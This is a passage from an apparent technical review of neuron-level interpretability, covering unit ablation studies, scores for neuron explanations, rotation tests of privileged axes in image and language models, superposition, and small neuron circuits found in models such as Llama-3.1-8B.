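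Morcos and colleagues removed units one at a time and found that a unit's selectivity poorly predicted how much its removal harmed performance. The correlation was 0.095 in a small network that classified handwritten digits and −0.43 in a network that classified ten kinds of object. In the second network, removing the more selective units tended to do less harm, mostly because of the early layers. They concluded that studying highly selective units might be a misleading way to understand networks.

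In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) replied that overall accuracy was the wrong thing to measure. They removed a unit that responds to beds from a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of place. Overall accuracy fell from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23% and on bedrooms by 15%. Overall accuracy is the average over all 365 classes, so even a loss of 23 percentage points on one class lowers it by only 0.06 points. Removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy on the "waterfall" class by 50%. In a different network that Feucht and Bau describe, removing a "snow" unit lowered accuracy on "ski resort" by 9–10%.

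These cases are good evidence because ablating the units harms the classes their labels would predict. The general pattern is less clear. Zhou and colleagues found that ablating more selective units did more damage to the worst-affected class, but *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018) reports that the correlation had a magnitude of only about 0.22, and that some selective units were critical to a class while many were unimportant. Picking the worst-affected of 365 classes after the ablation also inflates the measured damage. The test is more convincing when the class is named in advance, as the label "bed" allows.

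Redundancy between units explains part of the disagreement. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes a study in which Amjad and colleagues got results consistent with those of Morcos and colleagues when they removed single units, but found selectivity mildly beneficial when they removed several together. Zhou and colleagues also found that the effect grew as they removed more units. Removing the five units most important to a class reduced accuracy on that class by about 28% on average, and removing ten reduced it by more than 40%, while removing random units had almost no effect.

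Ablation can only show what happens to a network that has learned to rely on a unit, so Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, instead trained networks to have more or less selectivity by adding the average selectivity of all hidden units to the training objective. In an 18-layer network trained on small photographs, lowering the average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 raised accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. In a 20-layer network on an easier task, selectivity could fall to about a twentieth of its usual level while accuracy fell by only about 2%. Raising selectivity always reduced accuracy, which dropped to about 25% in the 18-layer network at the strongest setting.

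Leavitt and Morcos tested whether the networks had kept their selectivity but rotated it away from the unit axes, so that it lay in weighted combinations of units instead of single units. They searched for the combination with the highest selectivity and found that this maximum had fallen too, so training had reduced selectivity in general.

This supports the argument from width, since networks of the same width learned the same task about equally well with very different amounts of selectivity. But it doesn't settle what a selective unit does in an ordinary network, which could use such units even if it could learn the task without them. The experiments were also small, and *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) points out that they did not go beyond the 18-layer network.

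A class is only one kind of concept. Suppose a unit detects curves perfectly, and curves appear in every image from 500 of 1,000 classes and in no other images. The unit's class selectivity is then only about 0.33, because so many classes activate it. Morcos and colleagues acknowledged that their results might not extend to units selective for features.

### Scores that reward a wrong description

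Since then, researchers have paid more attention to the scores. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) uses a small example of six images: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A unit is active for the dogs and the cat, so the right description is "pet". The table adds a third score, intersection over union, which is the number of images where the unit is active and the concept is present, divided by the number where at least one of these is true.

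| Description | Precision | Recall | Intersection over union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Precision is perfect for "animal", which is too broad, and recall is perfect for "dog" and "cat", which are too narrow. Only intersection over union distinguishes "pet" from all three. (Oikarinen and colleagues swap the names "precision" and "recall" because they treat the description as a prediction of the unit's activity.)

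They turned this into two checks. The first deletes half of the concept's labels at random, which makes a correct description too narrow. The second adds as many false labels as there are true ones, which makes the description too broad. A sound score should fall in both cases. They applied the checks to 18 scores, using both idealized units and real units from image and language models. Only five scores passed throughout: correlation, cosine similarity, intersection over union, the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) and the area under the precision-recall curve.

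Asking people whether a unit's top examples fit a description measures only precision. Adding the false labels did not lower that score for any unit. Accuracy failed both checks because most concepts are rare. In the French example, a unit that was never active would be correct on about 95% of the sentences. Correlation passed on a uniform sample but failed when half the sample was drawn from the inputs that activate the unit most strongly, a common shortcut in work on language models.

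Oikarinen and colleagues also tested the scores on units with known meanings, such as those in a classifier's last layer. Correlation averaged 0.88 and precision 0.67, where 1 means that every correct description outranks every incorrect one. But all these scores compare activations with inputs, so even a perfect score doesn't show whether the network uses the unit.

*ConceptTracer* (2026), an interactive tool, rates single neurons against predefined concepts using two measures from information theory, called saliency and selectivity. The paper describes this kind of analysis as underexplored compared with methods that train a second network to find features.

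### How much data a score needs

A good score can still be wrong if it rests on too few inputs. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, worked out how far a measured score can be from its true value. For recall, with probability at least 1 − δ, the error is at most

√(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

where n is the number of inputs that show the concept. With 500 French sentences and δ = 0.05, this is about 6 percentage points, so the unit's recall of 40% could really be anything from 34% to 46%. If only 10 of the 10,000 sentences had been French, the margin would be 43 points. The size of the whole dataset hardly matters if the concept is rare.

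Searching through many candidates makes the problem worse, because the best score is likely to be partly due to chance. Yan and colleagues allow for this by dividing δ by the number of candidate concepts. The same reasoning applies when someone fixes the concept and searches through units. For the 14,336 neurons in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the margin with 500 French sentences grows from 6 points to nearly 12. Scoring the best neuron on fresh data brings the margin back to 6 points.

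Yan and colleagues also propose testing whether a label is stable by drawing many samples from the same dataset, with repeats allowed, and labeling the unit afresh on each. If the label is "French" in 95 of 100 samples, it doesn't depend on a few particular sentences. This test can't detect the illusion in BERT, however, because samples drawn from Quora questions contain only Quora questions, and detecting the illusion requires data from another source.

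### An order for the tests

The order of the tests matters, because a concept chosen after looking at a unit's activations will nearly always fit some of them.

1. Fix the concept and the layer. Write down what counts as an example, including the awkward cases, and which output the unit should affect. For "bank", decide now whether both senses count.

2. Search for the best unit on one part of the data. Probes, top examples and optimized images are all useful here, since they only have to suggest candidates.

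3. Score that unit on data that the search didn't use, including some from a different source. Give precision and recall at several thresholds, along with a score that penalizes both kinds of wrong description, and read examples from the whole range of activations. The invented French unit would fail at this point.

4. Ablate the unit and measure the effect on the output named at the start, separately for inputs with and without the concept. If nothing changes, remove the next-best candidates along with it, and try moving the activations towards their usual value for a different concept.

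5. Put other directions through the same search, scoring and ablation. These should include random directions, rotated axes (which the image study Network Dissection used as its baseline) and the best weighted combination of units. If random directions do as well, the result isn't evidence for the unit. If a combination does much better, the feature probably lies along a direction that the unit only partly matches.

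6. Repeat everything on networks trained from other random starts. Search again in each one, since the numbering of units is arbitrary. If the search succeeds only once, the label may still be right for that network, but it would be a mistake to expect such a unit in the next one.

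## Comparing a network's own axes with rotated ones

The most direct way to compare units with other directions is to rotate a layer's activations. Researchers run the network unchanged, record the activations and multiply them by a random rotation matrix. The rotation changes every coordinate but keeps the distance between the activations for any two inputs, so a linear classifier that uses all the coordinates can do as well on the rotated activations as on the originals. If single axes match concepts less well after the rotation, the network's own axes match those concepts better than random axes do.

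Suppose bass and treble vary independently with the same spread, and unit 1's output is the bass level, so the correlation between them is 1. Rotating the axes by 20 degrees lowers this correlation to 0.94, and rotating them by 45 degrees lowers it to 0.71. If the units had started at a random angle, another random rotation would not have changed the correlation on average.

### Two early results that seem to conflict

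Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found "no distinction between individual high level units and random linear combinations" of such units in image networks. VITALab's 2021 summary of the paper describes the test. To study a single unit, one looks at the images that activate it most. Szegedy and colleagues did the same for random directions and found that many of the top images were related in meaning. This cast doubt on the idea that networks sort the factors behind their data into separate coordinates.

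Network Dissection, a method that Bau and colleagues introduced in 2017, gave the opposite result. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), a longer account of the method, reports that interpretability fell significantly when the researchers randomly rotated the activations of AlexNet, an image classifier. If single units were interpretable only because most directions are, the rotation should have left about as many interpretable axes as before. For most of the five concepts the researchers compared, the best single unit was also a better match than the best axis after rotation.

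The two results are compatible because the tests measured different things. Szegedy and colleagues looked only at the images furthest along each direction, which tend to be alike whether or not the direction is special. The sentences that most activated random directions in BERT were alike for the same reason. Network Dissection measured how well each axis picked out concepts from a list. An axis whose top images all show dogs may not respond to most dogs and may respond weakly to many other things, so it can pass the 2013 test and fail the 2017 one.

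The later test is therefore better evidence about whether units are special, though its result depends on which concepts are listed and on how high an axis must score to count as a detector.

### The overlap score and its threshold

Network Dissection uses images in which people have marked the region that shows each concept, such as the pixels that belong to a lamp. The concepts include colours, textures, materials, parts, objects and scenes. A unit in a convolutional network applies the same weights at every position in an image, so it produces a map of activations. Bau and colleagues marked the region where the unit's activation was highest and compared it with the region people had marked. They measured the overlap by intersection over union again, here the area in both regions divided by the area in at least one. They counted a unit as a detector for a concept if its score for that concept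 was above 0.04.

Freiesleben considers this threshold surprisingly low and notes that Bau and colleagues don't explain it further. If the two regions are the same size, a score of 0.04 means they share less than 8% of their area. The best units that Bau and colleagues present reach only 0.30, which means that regions of equal size share 46% of their area. In ResNet, the network with the most interpretable units, only a small fraction of the units passed the threshold for any concept, and only about a quarter of the concepts had a unit that passed. Up to 37 units passed for "airplane".

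A unit can also get a low score when everything it marks belongs to the right object. The method marks only a unit's highest activations, so the marked region may be much smaller than the object. If the region lies entirely inside an airplane and is a twentieth of the airplane's size, the score is 0.05. A score near the threshold could therefore come from a unit that mostly responds to other things or from one that responds to a small part of the right thing.

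Freiesleben also objects that overlap doesn't show whether the network uses the unit. He points out that ablating single units reduced accuracy on the affected classes by only about 8% on average, and he expects that removing all 37 airplane units would do little harm. This prediction is a guess, and Zhou and colleagues' ablations of five or ten units at once suggest that the losses can add up.

These objections are good reasons not to call a unit with a score of 0.05 an airplane detector. They matter less for the comparison with rotated axes, because the same threshold applied to both sets of axes. Still, a count of detectors includes a unit that scores 0.041 and excludes one that scores 0.039. Later researchers replaced the count with an average that has no threshold.

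### Finding the best axis for each target

The newer method needs a set of targets to match. A target can be a unit in another network, a small volume of brain tissue in a scan (a voxel) or a property such as how pleasant a word is. de Varda and colleagues used the following version to study language models:

1. Record the layer's activations on a set of inputs, along with the value of every target on the same inputs.
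2. Divide the inputs into a training set (60%), a validation set (20%) and a test set (20%).
3. For each target, find the axis that correlates with it most strongly on the training set. A strong negative correlation counts as a match too.
4. Keep these pairs and measure their correlations on the test set, reversing the sign for pairs with a negative correlation in training. The average is the alignment score.
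5. Rotate the activations and repeat the matching and scoring.
6. Use the training set to learn the rotation that gives the highest alignment, and score it on the test set.

The fifth step uses rotations of different sizes. A rotation in many dimensions turns many separate planes, each by its own angle. Raising the rotation matrix Q to a power α between 0 and 1 multiplies all these angles by α, so a 60-degree turn becomes 30 degrees when α is 0.5. The axes go from the network's own at α = 0 to fully random at α = 1. De Varda and colleagues drew ten random rotations and usually measured the alignment at 11 values of α for each. If the alignment declines steadily as α grows, the original axes were better than nearby ones as well as a typical random set.

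The sixth step estimates the highest score that any set of perpendicular axes could reach. Ordinary gradient descent would soon make Q stretch the activations as well as rotate them. To avoid this, de Varda and colleagues write Q = exp(S), where S is a matrix with S_ij = −S_ji. Any such S gives a rotation, so training can adjust its entries freely. They start from the network's own axes and use the validation set to decide when to stop. The search may miss the best rotation, so the true maximum could be somewhat higher.

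### Why random axes also find good matches

Random axes do much better on this test than one might expect, because the method picks the best of them for each target.

Part of the advantage from searching many axes for the best match is luck, and scoring the chosen axis on new inputs removes that part. De Varda and colleagues compared models on 627 sentences, about 376 of which were in the training set. If 1,000 axes were pure noise, the best of them would correlate with a target at about 0.17 on the training sentences, but its correlation on the test sentences would average zero.

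The rest of the advantage remains on new inputs. Suppose a layer has 1,000 units, but its activations vary in only 100 dimensions, equally in each. A typical random axis has a correlation of about 0.1 with a target that lies in the same 100 dimensions. Some axes happen to point closer to the target, and the best of the 1,000 has a correlation of about 0.33. If the activations varied equally in all 1,000 dimensions, the best random axis would reach only about 0.11.

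The baseline is therefore the score for random rotations, which can be far above zero. A correlation of 0.27 between units in two models means little without the correlation for rotated axes to compare it with.

*Soft Matching Distance* (Khosla and Williams, 2023) describes a related problem, that keeping only each unit's best match makes a wide layer look similar to everything. In its example, two networks with three units each have nothing in common, and a third network has six units, one copy of each unit in the other two. Every unit in the small networks has an exact match in the large one, so both small networks score 1 against it, although they score 0 against each other.

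Their remedy, soft matching, makes each unit divide a fixed share of the match among its partners. The score is the largest possible value of

Σ Pᵢⱼ rᵢⱼ

where rᵢⱼ is the correlation between unit i in one network and unit j in the other, and Pᵢⱼ is the share of the match that goes to that pair. The shares for each unit must add up to 1/N, where N is the number of units in its own network. In the example, a unit in a small network has a share of ⅓, but its perfect partner in the large network can take only ⅙. The other half has to go to units with which it has no correlation, so the score is 0.5. If the two networks have the same width, soft matching gives the average correlation for the best one-to-one pairing.

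De Varda and colleagues kept the simpler best-match score. This makes their absolute scores hard to interpret, but it is less of a problem for the comparison with rotated axes, because rotation doesn't change a layer's width.

### Networks for images and sounds

Khosla and Williams first show the effect of rotation visually, using the 64 units in AlexNet's first layer. Each unit has a small patch of weights that can be displayed as a picture, and many of these pictures show clear edge detectors. After a random rotation, hardly any trace of the edges remains.

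They then applied soft matching to early and late layers of networks that classify small photographs. They compared networks that differed in their random starting weights, their design (ResNet20 and VGG16) or their training images (a set with 10 classes and one with 100). In each comparison, the networks matched better on their own axes than on rotated ones, and the match declined gradually as the rotation increased. If training had produced the same distances between images but left the axes to chance, rotation would have made no difference.

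This shows that some of the same axes recur, but not that they mean anything to people. Khosla and Williams say that most hidden units are not semantically meaningful, as far as they can tell. Their method is useful because it can detect agreement between units without anyone labeling them.

Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues extended the work to brain recordings in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks* (2025). They found that axes were consistent between individuals, between artificial networks with different designs and training objectives, and between brains and networks that handle the same sense. The special axes also had practical advantages, such as needing fewer active neurons and less wiring to the next stage. A full paper with the same title followed in 2026. De Varda and colleagues report that it found special axes in networks for both vision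 and hearing.

In *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025) tested whether such axes help a network do its task. They trained 180 image classifiers with an extra objective that pulled one layer's axes towards those of a reference network or pushed them away. At every layer, the networks that matched the reference were more accurate, and the difference was larger in deeper layers.

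This result is hard to interpret. Networks that copy a trained reference get help that the other group doesn't. Soft matching also depends on the distances between inputs, so pushing the score down may have damaged what the layer represented as well as changing its axes. A fairer test would keep those distances the same in both groups and change only the axes.

### Twelve language models

De Varda and colleagues then ran the rotation test on 12 language models from six families, with between 124 million and 3 billion parameters. Nine were transformers (GPT-2, Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Pythia), and three were Mamba models, which have no attention blocks. The researchers measured the residual stream, where the architecture gives little reason to expect special axes, and averaged it over the tokens of each sentence.

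An axis can be special in two ways. It can recur in other systems, or it can line up with something people can interpret. Researchers test for recurrence by comparing a model with other models or with the brain, and for interpretable content by comparing it with linguistic properties.

The comparison between models paired Pythia-160M with each of the 11 other models and with a second copy of itself that had a different random start. The average alignment was 0.27 on the models' own axes and 0.25 after a random rotation. The two copies of Pythia-160M matched best, at 0.30, but rotation lowered their score by about as much as for the other pairs. Sharing a design therefore made the models more similar overall, but their alignment didn't depend noticeably more on using their own axes.

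The brain data came from nine people who read sentences in a scanner in one or both of two experiments. De Varda and colleagues selected the voxels that responded most reliably in each person's language areas and matched each voxel to a single axis. They held out whole passages of text for testing because neighbouring sentences share a topic and would have made the task too easy.

They used five sets of linguistic properties:

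- whether an invented word has a well-formed ending
- whether a sentence is grammatical, with 12 kinds of grammatical contrast
- whether a phrase puts something in the right category, as in "caterpillars, and other insects" rather than "gems"
- how strongly people associate a word with each of six senses
- how pleasant, exciting and controllable people find what a word refers to

| Target | Own axes minus random rotation | Own axes better in |
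|---|---|---|
| Units in another model | 0.021 | 12 of 12 pairs |
| Brain responses, first data set | 0.011 | 12 of 12 models |
| Brain responses, second data set | 0.019 | 12 of 12 models |
| Endings of invented words | 0.038 | 11 of 12 models |
| Grammar | 0.018 | 12 of 12 models |
| Categories | 0.046 | 10 of 12 models |
| Senses | 0.054 | 11 of 12 models |
| Emotional ratings | 0.032 | 9 of 12 models |

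The brain scores were low, at 0.065 and 0.071 on the models' own axes. Noise in the scans explains much of this, since the same voxel's responses to the same sentences in two sessions correlated at only about 0.09 and 0.13. Randomly rotating the models' axes reduced the match by 17% in the first data set and 27% in the second.

De Varda and colleagues checked all eight targets at four depths. The average difference favoured the models' own axes in all 32 cases and was statistically significant in 28, so the advantage didn't come from one unusual layer. It was less secure in the second set of brain data, where it became marginal when they counted only positive correlations as matches. They attribute this to a peculiarity of the largest GPT-2 model.

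### How far the axes fall short of the best rotation

The best rotation did much better than the models' own axes on the linguistic properties and on other models' units. With the best rotation for each set, the average correlation was 0.78 for grammar, 0.68 for invented words and about 0.6 for each of the other three. A single rotation shared by all the linguistic properties did about as well, so giving each property its own rotation doesn't by itself explain the high correlations.

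The linguistic properties include only 23 targets: 12 grammatical contrasts, six senses, three emotional ratings and two other yes-or-no questions. Every model has hundreds of axes, so the rotation only has to point one axis at each target and can leave the rest anywhere. The high ceiling shows that the stream contains good directions for these properties and that they are close enough to perpendicular for one set of axes to fit them. It doesn't show that a rotation could make every axis in the layer meaningful.

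For the brain data, the models' own axes came closer to the ceiling. Across all the language voxels in the first data set, the scores were 0.037 for random axes, 0.044 for the models' own axes and 0.057 for the best rotation. The models' own axes therefore scored about a third of the way from random axes to the best rotation, as they did in the second data set.

De Varda and colleagues call the axes "partially canonical", meaning that they are neither arbitrary nor the best available. In image networks and the sensory areas of the brain, the original axes are much closer to the best rotation. De Varda and colleagues suggest that language may require the same units to serve more purposes at once. But the difference may have nothing to do with language, because the two sets of experiments may also differ in the kind of layer. Image networks commonly apply a ReLU to each unit, while the residual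 stream does not.

### Readouts from fewer units

De Varda and colleagues also examined how many units it takes to read a property from the stream. They trained a linear model to predict each linguistic property from all the units and measured the kurtosis of its weights, which is high when a few weights are much larger than the rest. In every network, the weights were more concentrated with the original axes than with randomly rotated ones.

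De Varda and colleagues describe these concentrated weights as the model reading each property from a small subset of its units, but their experiment doesn't show this. They fitted the readout themselves, and the model's later layers may use the information differently or not at all. The weights do show that a few of the original units are more useful for finding these properties than a few random axes. De Varda and colleagues suggest that concentrating each property in a few units could also keep different kinds of information from interfering, but they didn't test this.

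### Growth during training

If the advantage came from the architecture alone, it should exist before training. De Varda and colleagues looked for it at 29 points in the training of Pythia models of five sizes. Each time, they compared two models with different random starting weights and a different order of training data. Before training, the difference between original and rotated axes averaged 0.003, not statistically distinguishable from zero. By the end of training, it averaged 0.014. It grew in all five sizes, with the largest increase after about 60 billion tokens.

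In the four larger sizes, the match between units peaked early in training, fell and only partly recovered. The scores for rotated axes followed the same course, but the gap between the two grew slowly throughout, so the units' advantage over rotated axes wasn't just a result of the models becoming more alike. Training therefore made the units' axes special, which fits the evidence about the Adam optimizer, although this experiment didn't vary the optimizer.

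### A small difference in nearly every model

A correlation of 0.27 accounts for about 7.3% of the variation in a target, and a correlation of 0.25 accounts for about 6.3%. One of the model's own axes therefore accounts for only about one percentage point more of the variation than a randomly rotated axis.

A small difference can still be real if it appears consistently. If the axes were arbitrary, the original ones would do better about half the time, and they would have a 1 in 4,096 chance of doing better in all of 12 independent comparisons. The comparisons between models weren't fully independent, because every pair included Pythia-160M. But the original axes also did better in the brain and language tests, which don't have that problem. The axes of the residual stream are therefore probably not arbitrary.

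A network's own axes can match features better than random axes do without each having a single meaning. Suppose a layer has 1,000 units and represents 1,000 independent features of equal variance, and one unit mixes 25 of them equally. Its correlation with each of the 25 is 1/√25, or 0.2. The best of 1,000 random axes would reach only about 0.11 with any given feature, so the unit would score higher even though it responds to 25 of them.

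For the argument from width, the results mean that training can make a unit more closely related to an aspect of the problem than a random direction is, even where the architecture doesn't favour the unit. Someone who looks for grammatical information in single coordinates of the stream will find more than expected by chance, but will miss most of the information in the best directions.

### Agreement that superposition hides

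Two networks' units can also match poorly even when their features match well. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* explains how this happens when units mix features. If a unit in one network carries a single feature and its partner in another mixes that feature equally with two others, their correlation is 1/√3, or 0.58. If one network's units combine features 1 and 2, 3 and 4, and so on, while the other's combine 2 and 3, 4 and 5, and so on, the best pairs have a correlation of only 0.5, even though the two networks represent nearly all the same features.

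Rotation can't always match two networks that combine the same features differently. If one network has a unit for features 1 and 2 and another for features 3 and 4, no weighted sum of those units can reproduce a second network's unit for features 2 and 3 without bringing in feature 1 or feature 4. So when layers hold more features than units, even the best rotation may understate how much two networks have in common.

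The researchers tested this by training an SAE on each network and comparing the SAEs' entries instead of the networks' units. In the toy models with 64 known features, the soft-matching score rose sharply for networks with 16 or 32 neurons. It fell for networks with eight neurons, possibly because the two networks had learned fewer of the same features. In pairs of full-sized image networks trained from different random starts, the score rose in a late layer of ResNet50 but fell in a middle one. It rose in both layers tested in a vision transformer.

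The toy models are the stronger evidence, because the researchers could inspect which features each neuron carried. Nobody knows the larger networks' true features, and the researchers acknowledge that the SAEs might have constructed new representations instead of separating existing ones. The SAEs also lose information. Linear regression usually predicted one network from the other less well with SAE entries on both sides than with the original units.

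The paper also suggests that separately trained networks may learn similar mixtures. If language models do too, some of the small advantage that de Varda and colleagues found when comparing models would come from units that respond to the same unrelated things in each model.

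## Neurons and learned features in language models

MLP neurons have a privileged basis, unlike the residual stream that de Varda and colleagues studied, so individual neurons are more likely to match features. But much of the field had stopped interpreting neurons individually and instead trained SAEs or transcoders to find better directions. Since late 2025, several groups have reported that neurons are worth re-examining, though researchers still disputed the results at the end of November 2026.

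### Why researchers turned to learned features

In 2023, a team at OpenAI that included Steven Bills and Nick Cammarata had GPT-4 write short explanations of the neurons in a GPT-2 model. They scored each explanation by how much of the variation in the neuron's activation it captured. According to *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, GPT-4's explanations captured more than half of the variation for only 5,203 of about 307,000 neurons, or 1.7%. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from October 2026, calls this the team's most generous measure. He recalls that Anthropic researchers rated the neurons of a small one-layer model in 2023 and gave the median neuron 0 out of a possible 14.

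A low score alone doesn't show whether a neuron has no short description or GPT-4 failed to find one.

In sparse probing, a researcher chooses a concept and trains a probe to detect it using only a few neurons. As Shabalin and Piotrowski recount, Gurnee and colleagues (2023) showed that a few neurons are often enough. This result encouraged the view that polysemantic neurons are combinations of underlying features, which a second network might separate. Paulo and colleagues (2025) later found that SAE features scored as more interpretable than neurons, and that transcoder features scored higher still.

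According to Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, researchers also moved away from neurons because the way a model represents a concept seemed to change from one layer to the next, and because facts seemed to depend on many neurons at once.

### Three meanings of "interpretable neurons"

Someone who calls neurons interpretable may be making any of these claims:

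- A few neurons are enough for some behaviour, so the model still shows it when the others are ablated.
- A neuron is more meaningful than a random direction in the same layer.
- A neuron has one meaning.

None of them implies the others. In the mixed code for coloured shapes, three units were enough to tell four items apart, although none of the three represented anything a person would name. The unit that mixed 25 features still matched each of them better than the best of 1,000 random axes did. Even when each neuron has one meaning, a task can require too many neurons for any small group to be enough. If 5,000 neurons each responded to the name of one town, a model that relied on them to recognise towns would need all 5,000.

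The comparisons from 2023 to 2025 were mostly about whether a neuron has one meaning. Much of the newer evidence is about how many neurons a behaviour needs.

### Subject-verb agreement with about 200 neurons

Arora and colleagues looked for the MLP neurons that Llama 3.1 8B needs to match a verb to its subject. Their examples come in pairs, one with a plural subject and one with a singular subject. For instance, "The parents" should continue with "are", and "The parent" with "is". Some include a distracting noun, as in "The athlete that the managers like", which should continue with "does". The researchers measured the model's preference, m, as its score for the right verb form minus its score for the wrong one.

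A circuit in this test is a set of neurons. Arora and colleagues ablated neurons by fixing them at their average activations, and judged each circuit by two numbers:

faithfulness = (m with only the circuit active − m with all neurons ablated) / (m in the intact model − m with all neurons ablated)

completeness = (m with only the circuit ablated − m with all neurons ablated) / (m in the intact model − m with all neurons ablated)

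A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1, because it preserves the whole preference by itself. Its completeness is 0, because nothing outside the circuit can produce the preference. Despite the name, a lower completeness is better. Suppose m is 4.2 in the intact model and 0.2 with all neurons ablated. If m is 3.8 with only the circuit active, the faithfulness is 3.6/4, or 0.9. If m is 0.6 with only the circuit ablated, the completeness is 0.4/4, or 0.1.

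Completeness can show that a circuit is missing a unit when faithfulness does not. In the earlier example, either of two identical French units was enough to switch a later layer to French vocabulary. A circuit that contained only one of them would have perfect faithfulness, but its completeness would be 1, the worst possible score, because the other unit does the same job.

Arora and colleagues chose the neurons by estimating how much each one contributes to m. They multiplied the change in a neuron's activation between the two sentences of a pair by the slope of m, which is how fast m changes with that activation. The slope varies as the activation changes, so the usual method, integrated gradients, averages it over several steps, but this can be noisy in deep networks. A newer method, RelP, freezes the nonlinear parts of the model at their current values, so one slope is enough. The researchers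 ranked the neurons on 300 pairs for each type of sentence, kept the highest-ranked ones and tested them on 40 new pairs in the unaltered model.

With RelP, about 200 neurons, less than 0.05% of the model's MLP neurons, gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. Circuits of SAE features were no smaller. Unlike neurons, SAEs leave part of the activations unexplained, and the test allowed an SAE circuit to include this error as one of its parts.

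Earlier comparisons had made neurons look much worse, partly because they used the 4,096 entries of the MLP block's output, after the matrix W₂, instead of the neurons' 14,336 activations before it. Suppose a single neuron's activation indicates whether the subject is singular or plural. The neuron multiplies its activation by its own column of W₂ and adds the result to the output. That column typically has thousands of nonzero entries, so a circuit made of output entries has to include thousands of them to preserve this one neuron's contribution. Arora and colleagues found that circuits were about 100 times smaller when they used the activations before W₂.

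This is strong evidence that a few neurons are enough for agreement in these sentences, but weaker evidence about what each neuron means. The test contains only four types of sentence, so a neuron in the circuit could also respond to legal citations without the test revealing it. The 200 neurons also don't produce agreement alone, because the attention blocks keep working throughout. Arora and colleagues found clearer evidence of what neurons represent in a task that required going from a city to its state and then to the state's capital. They found small sets of neurons that encoded the intermediate state, and changing them changed the model's answer.

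### Six neurons for "an"

Arora and colleagues chose a behaviour and then looked for its neurons. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, started from the neurons instead. They ran Llama-3.1-8B on ten million prompts and recorded the five neurons in each layer that most influenced the predicted next token. They then linked neurons that appeared together more often than expected from their individual frequencies, and used an algorithm to divide the resulting network of links into groups they call communities.

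To test a group, they compared the model's next-token probabilities before and after an intervention by their KL divergence:

D(p, q) = Σ p log(p/q)

Here p is the original probability of each token, q is its probability after the intervention, and the sum runs over all tokens. The divergence is 0 if the probabilities don't change. If one token originally had a probability of 100%, a divergence of 0.7 means its probability fell to about 50%, and 0.2 means it fell to about 82%.

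A group passed on a given prompt only if three conditions held. Removing the group had to cause a divergence of at least 0.7. Keeping it while removing the other MLP neurons in the same layers could cause a divergence of at most 0.2. Removing nearly all the neurons in those layers, including the group, also had to cause a divergence of at least 0.7, because preserving a prediction is trivial if the layers weren't contributing to it. The tests always left in place a few neurons that influence most predictions.

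After "an", one group of six neurons in six layers favours words that start with a vowel. Of the 20,339 prompts on which the full group passed, 99.7% ended in "an". Shilov and colleagues also sampled 8,000 prompts that ended in "an", whether or not the group had passed on them. Removing the six neurons caused a median divergence of 4.99, while removing six random neurons usually changed almost nothing. Keeping only the six and four of the always-influential neurons, out of the 86,016 neurons in those layers, gave a median divergence of 0.053. The group therefore does well on both precision and recall, which many labels for neurons do not.

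But no single member is essential. When the researchers removed any one of the six, the average divergence stayed between 0.06 and 0.07. The neuron in layer 14 had the strongest effect. Keeping only that neuron of the six gave a divergence of 0.68, compared with 4.56 when all six were removed. Two of the others could replace most of its effect, so these neurons are partly redundant, like the two French units. Other groups are less redundant. In one that copies names from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raised the average divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

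Shilov and colleagues have not yet found such a group for most predictions. They counted a prompt as explained if some group of at most 128 neurons passed the tests in at least one layer. Only 10.3% of new prompts met this standard, compared with 3% for random groups. The figure fell to 8.7% when the same group had to explain at least four layers, and to 3.3% when it had to explain twelve.

Even the 10.3% consists largely of simple behaviours. When a language model sorted the groups by function, 42.3% of them completed common phrases such as "each other", and 19.5% made a particular token less likely. Retrieval and computation, including arithmetic, accounted for only 2.9% of the explained prompts. But the method would miss many groups. It covers only the last token of a prompt, and each division puts a neuron in only one group, although a neuron may take part in several behaviours. The true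 share could therefore be much higher than 10.3%.

### How many neurons a whole prediction needs

A researcher can also test how many neurons a model needs to predict ordinary text by keeping only the most active ones on each token. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, did this with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many small MLP blocks. When they ablated the weakest 92.2% of the activations in those blocks, the model's loss, a measure of its prediction errors, rose by only 2.9%.

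In a reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) points out that this left one block untouched, the "shared expert" that processes every token. With this block included, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons. Ranking all the neurons together reduced the share needed for the same loss to 12%.

inneratom-ai also applied the 2.9% limit to 23 models. Within each family of ordinary models, the larger ones needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The same percentage is a stricter limit for a large model, whose loss is usually lower to begin with, so some of the increase may come from the choice of limit. It seems unlikely to explain a twentyfold rise.

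These figures are consistent with the six neurons for "an", because a single behaviour can depend on a handful of neurons while a complete prediction, which combines many behaviours, depends on hundreds of thousands. The figures also don't measure whether each neuron has one meaning. Even if every neuron in the largest Gemma 3 model had a perfect label, explaining one predicted token at this level of accuracy would take about 286,000 labels.

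### Transcoder features that match neurons

A transcoder never receives the activations of the neurons in the MLP block it imitates. Its features usually start in random directions, and training can move them to any direction that helps the imitation. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that many come to match single neurons.

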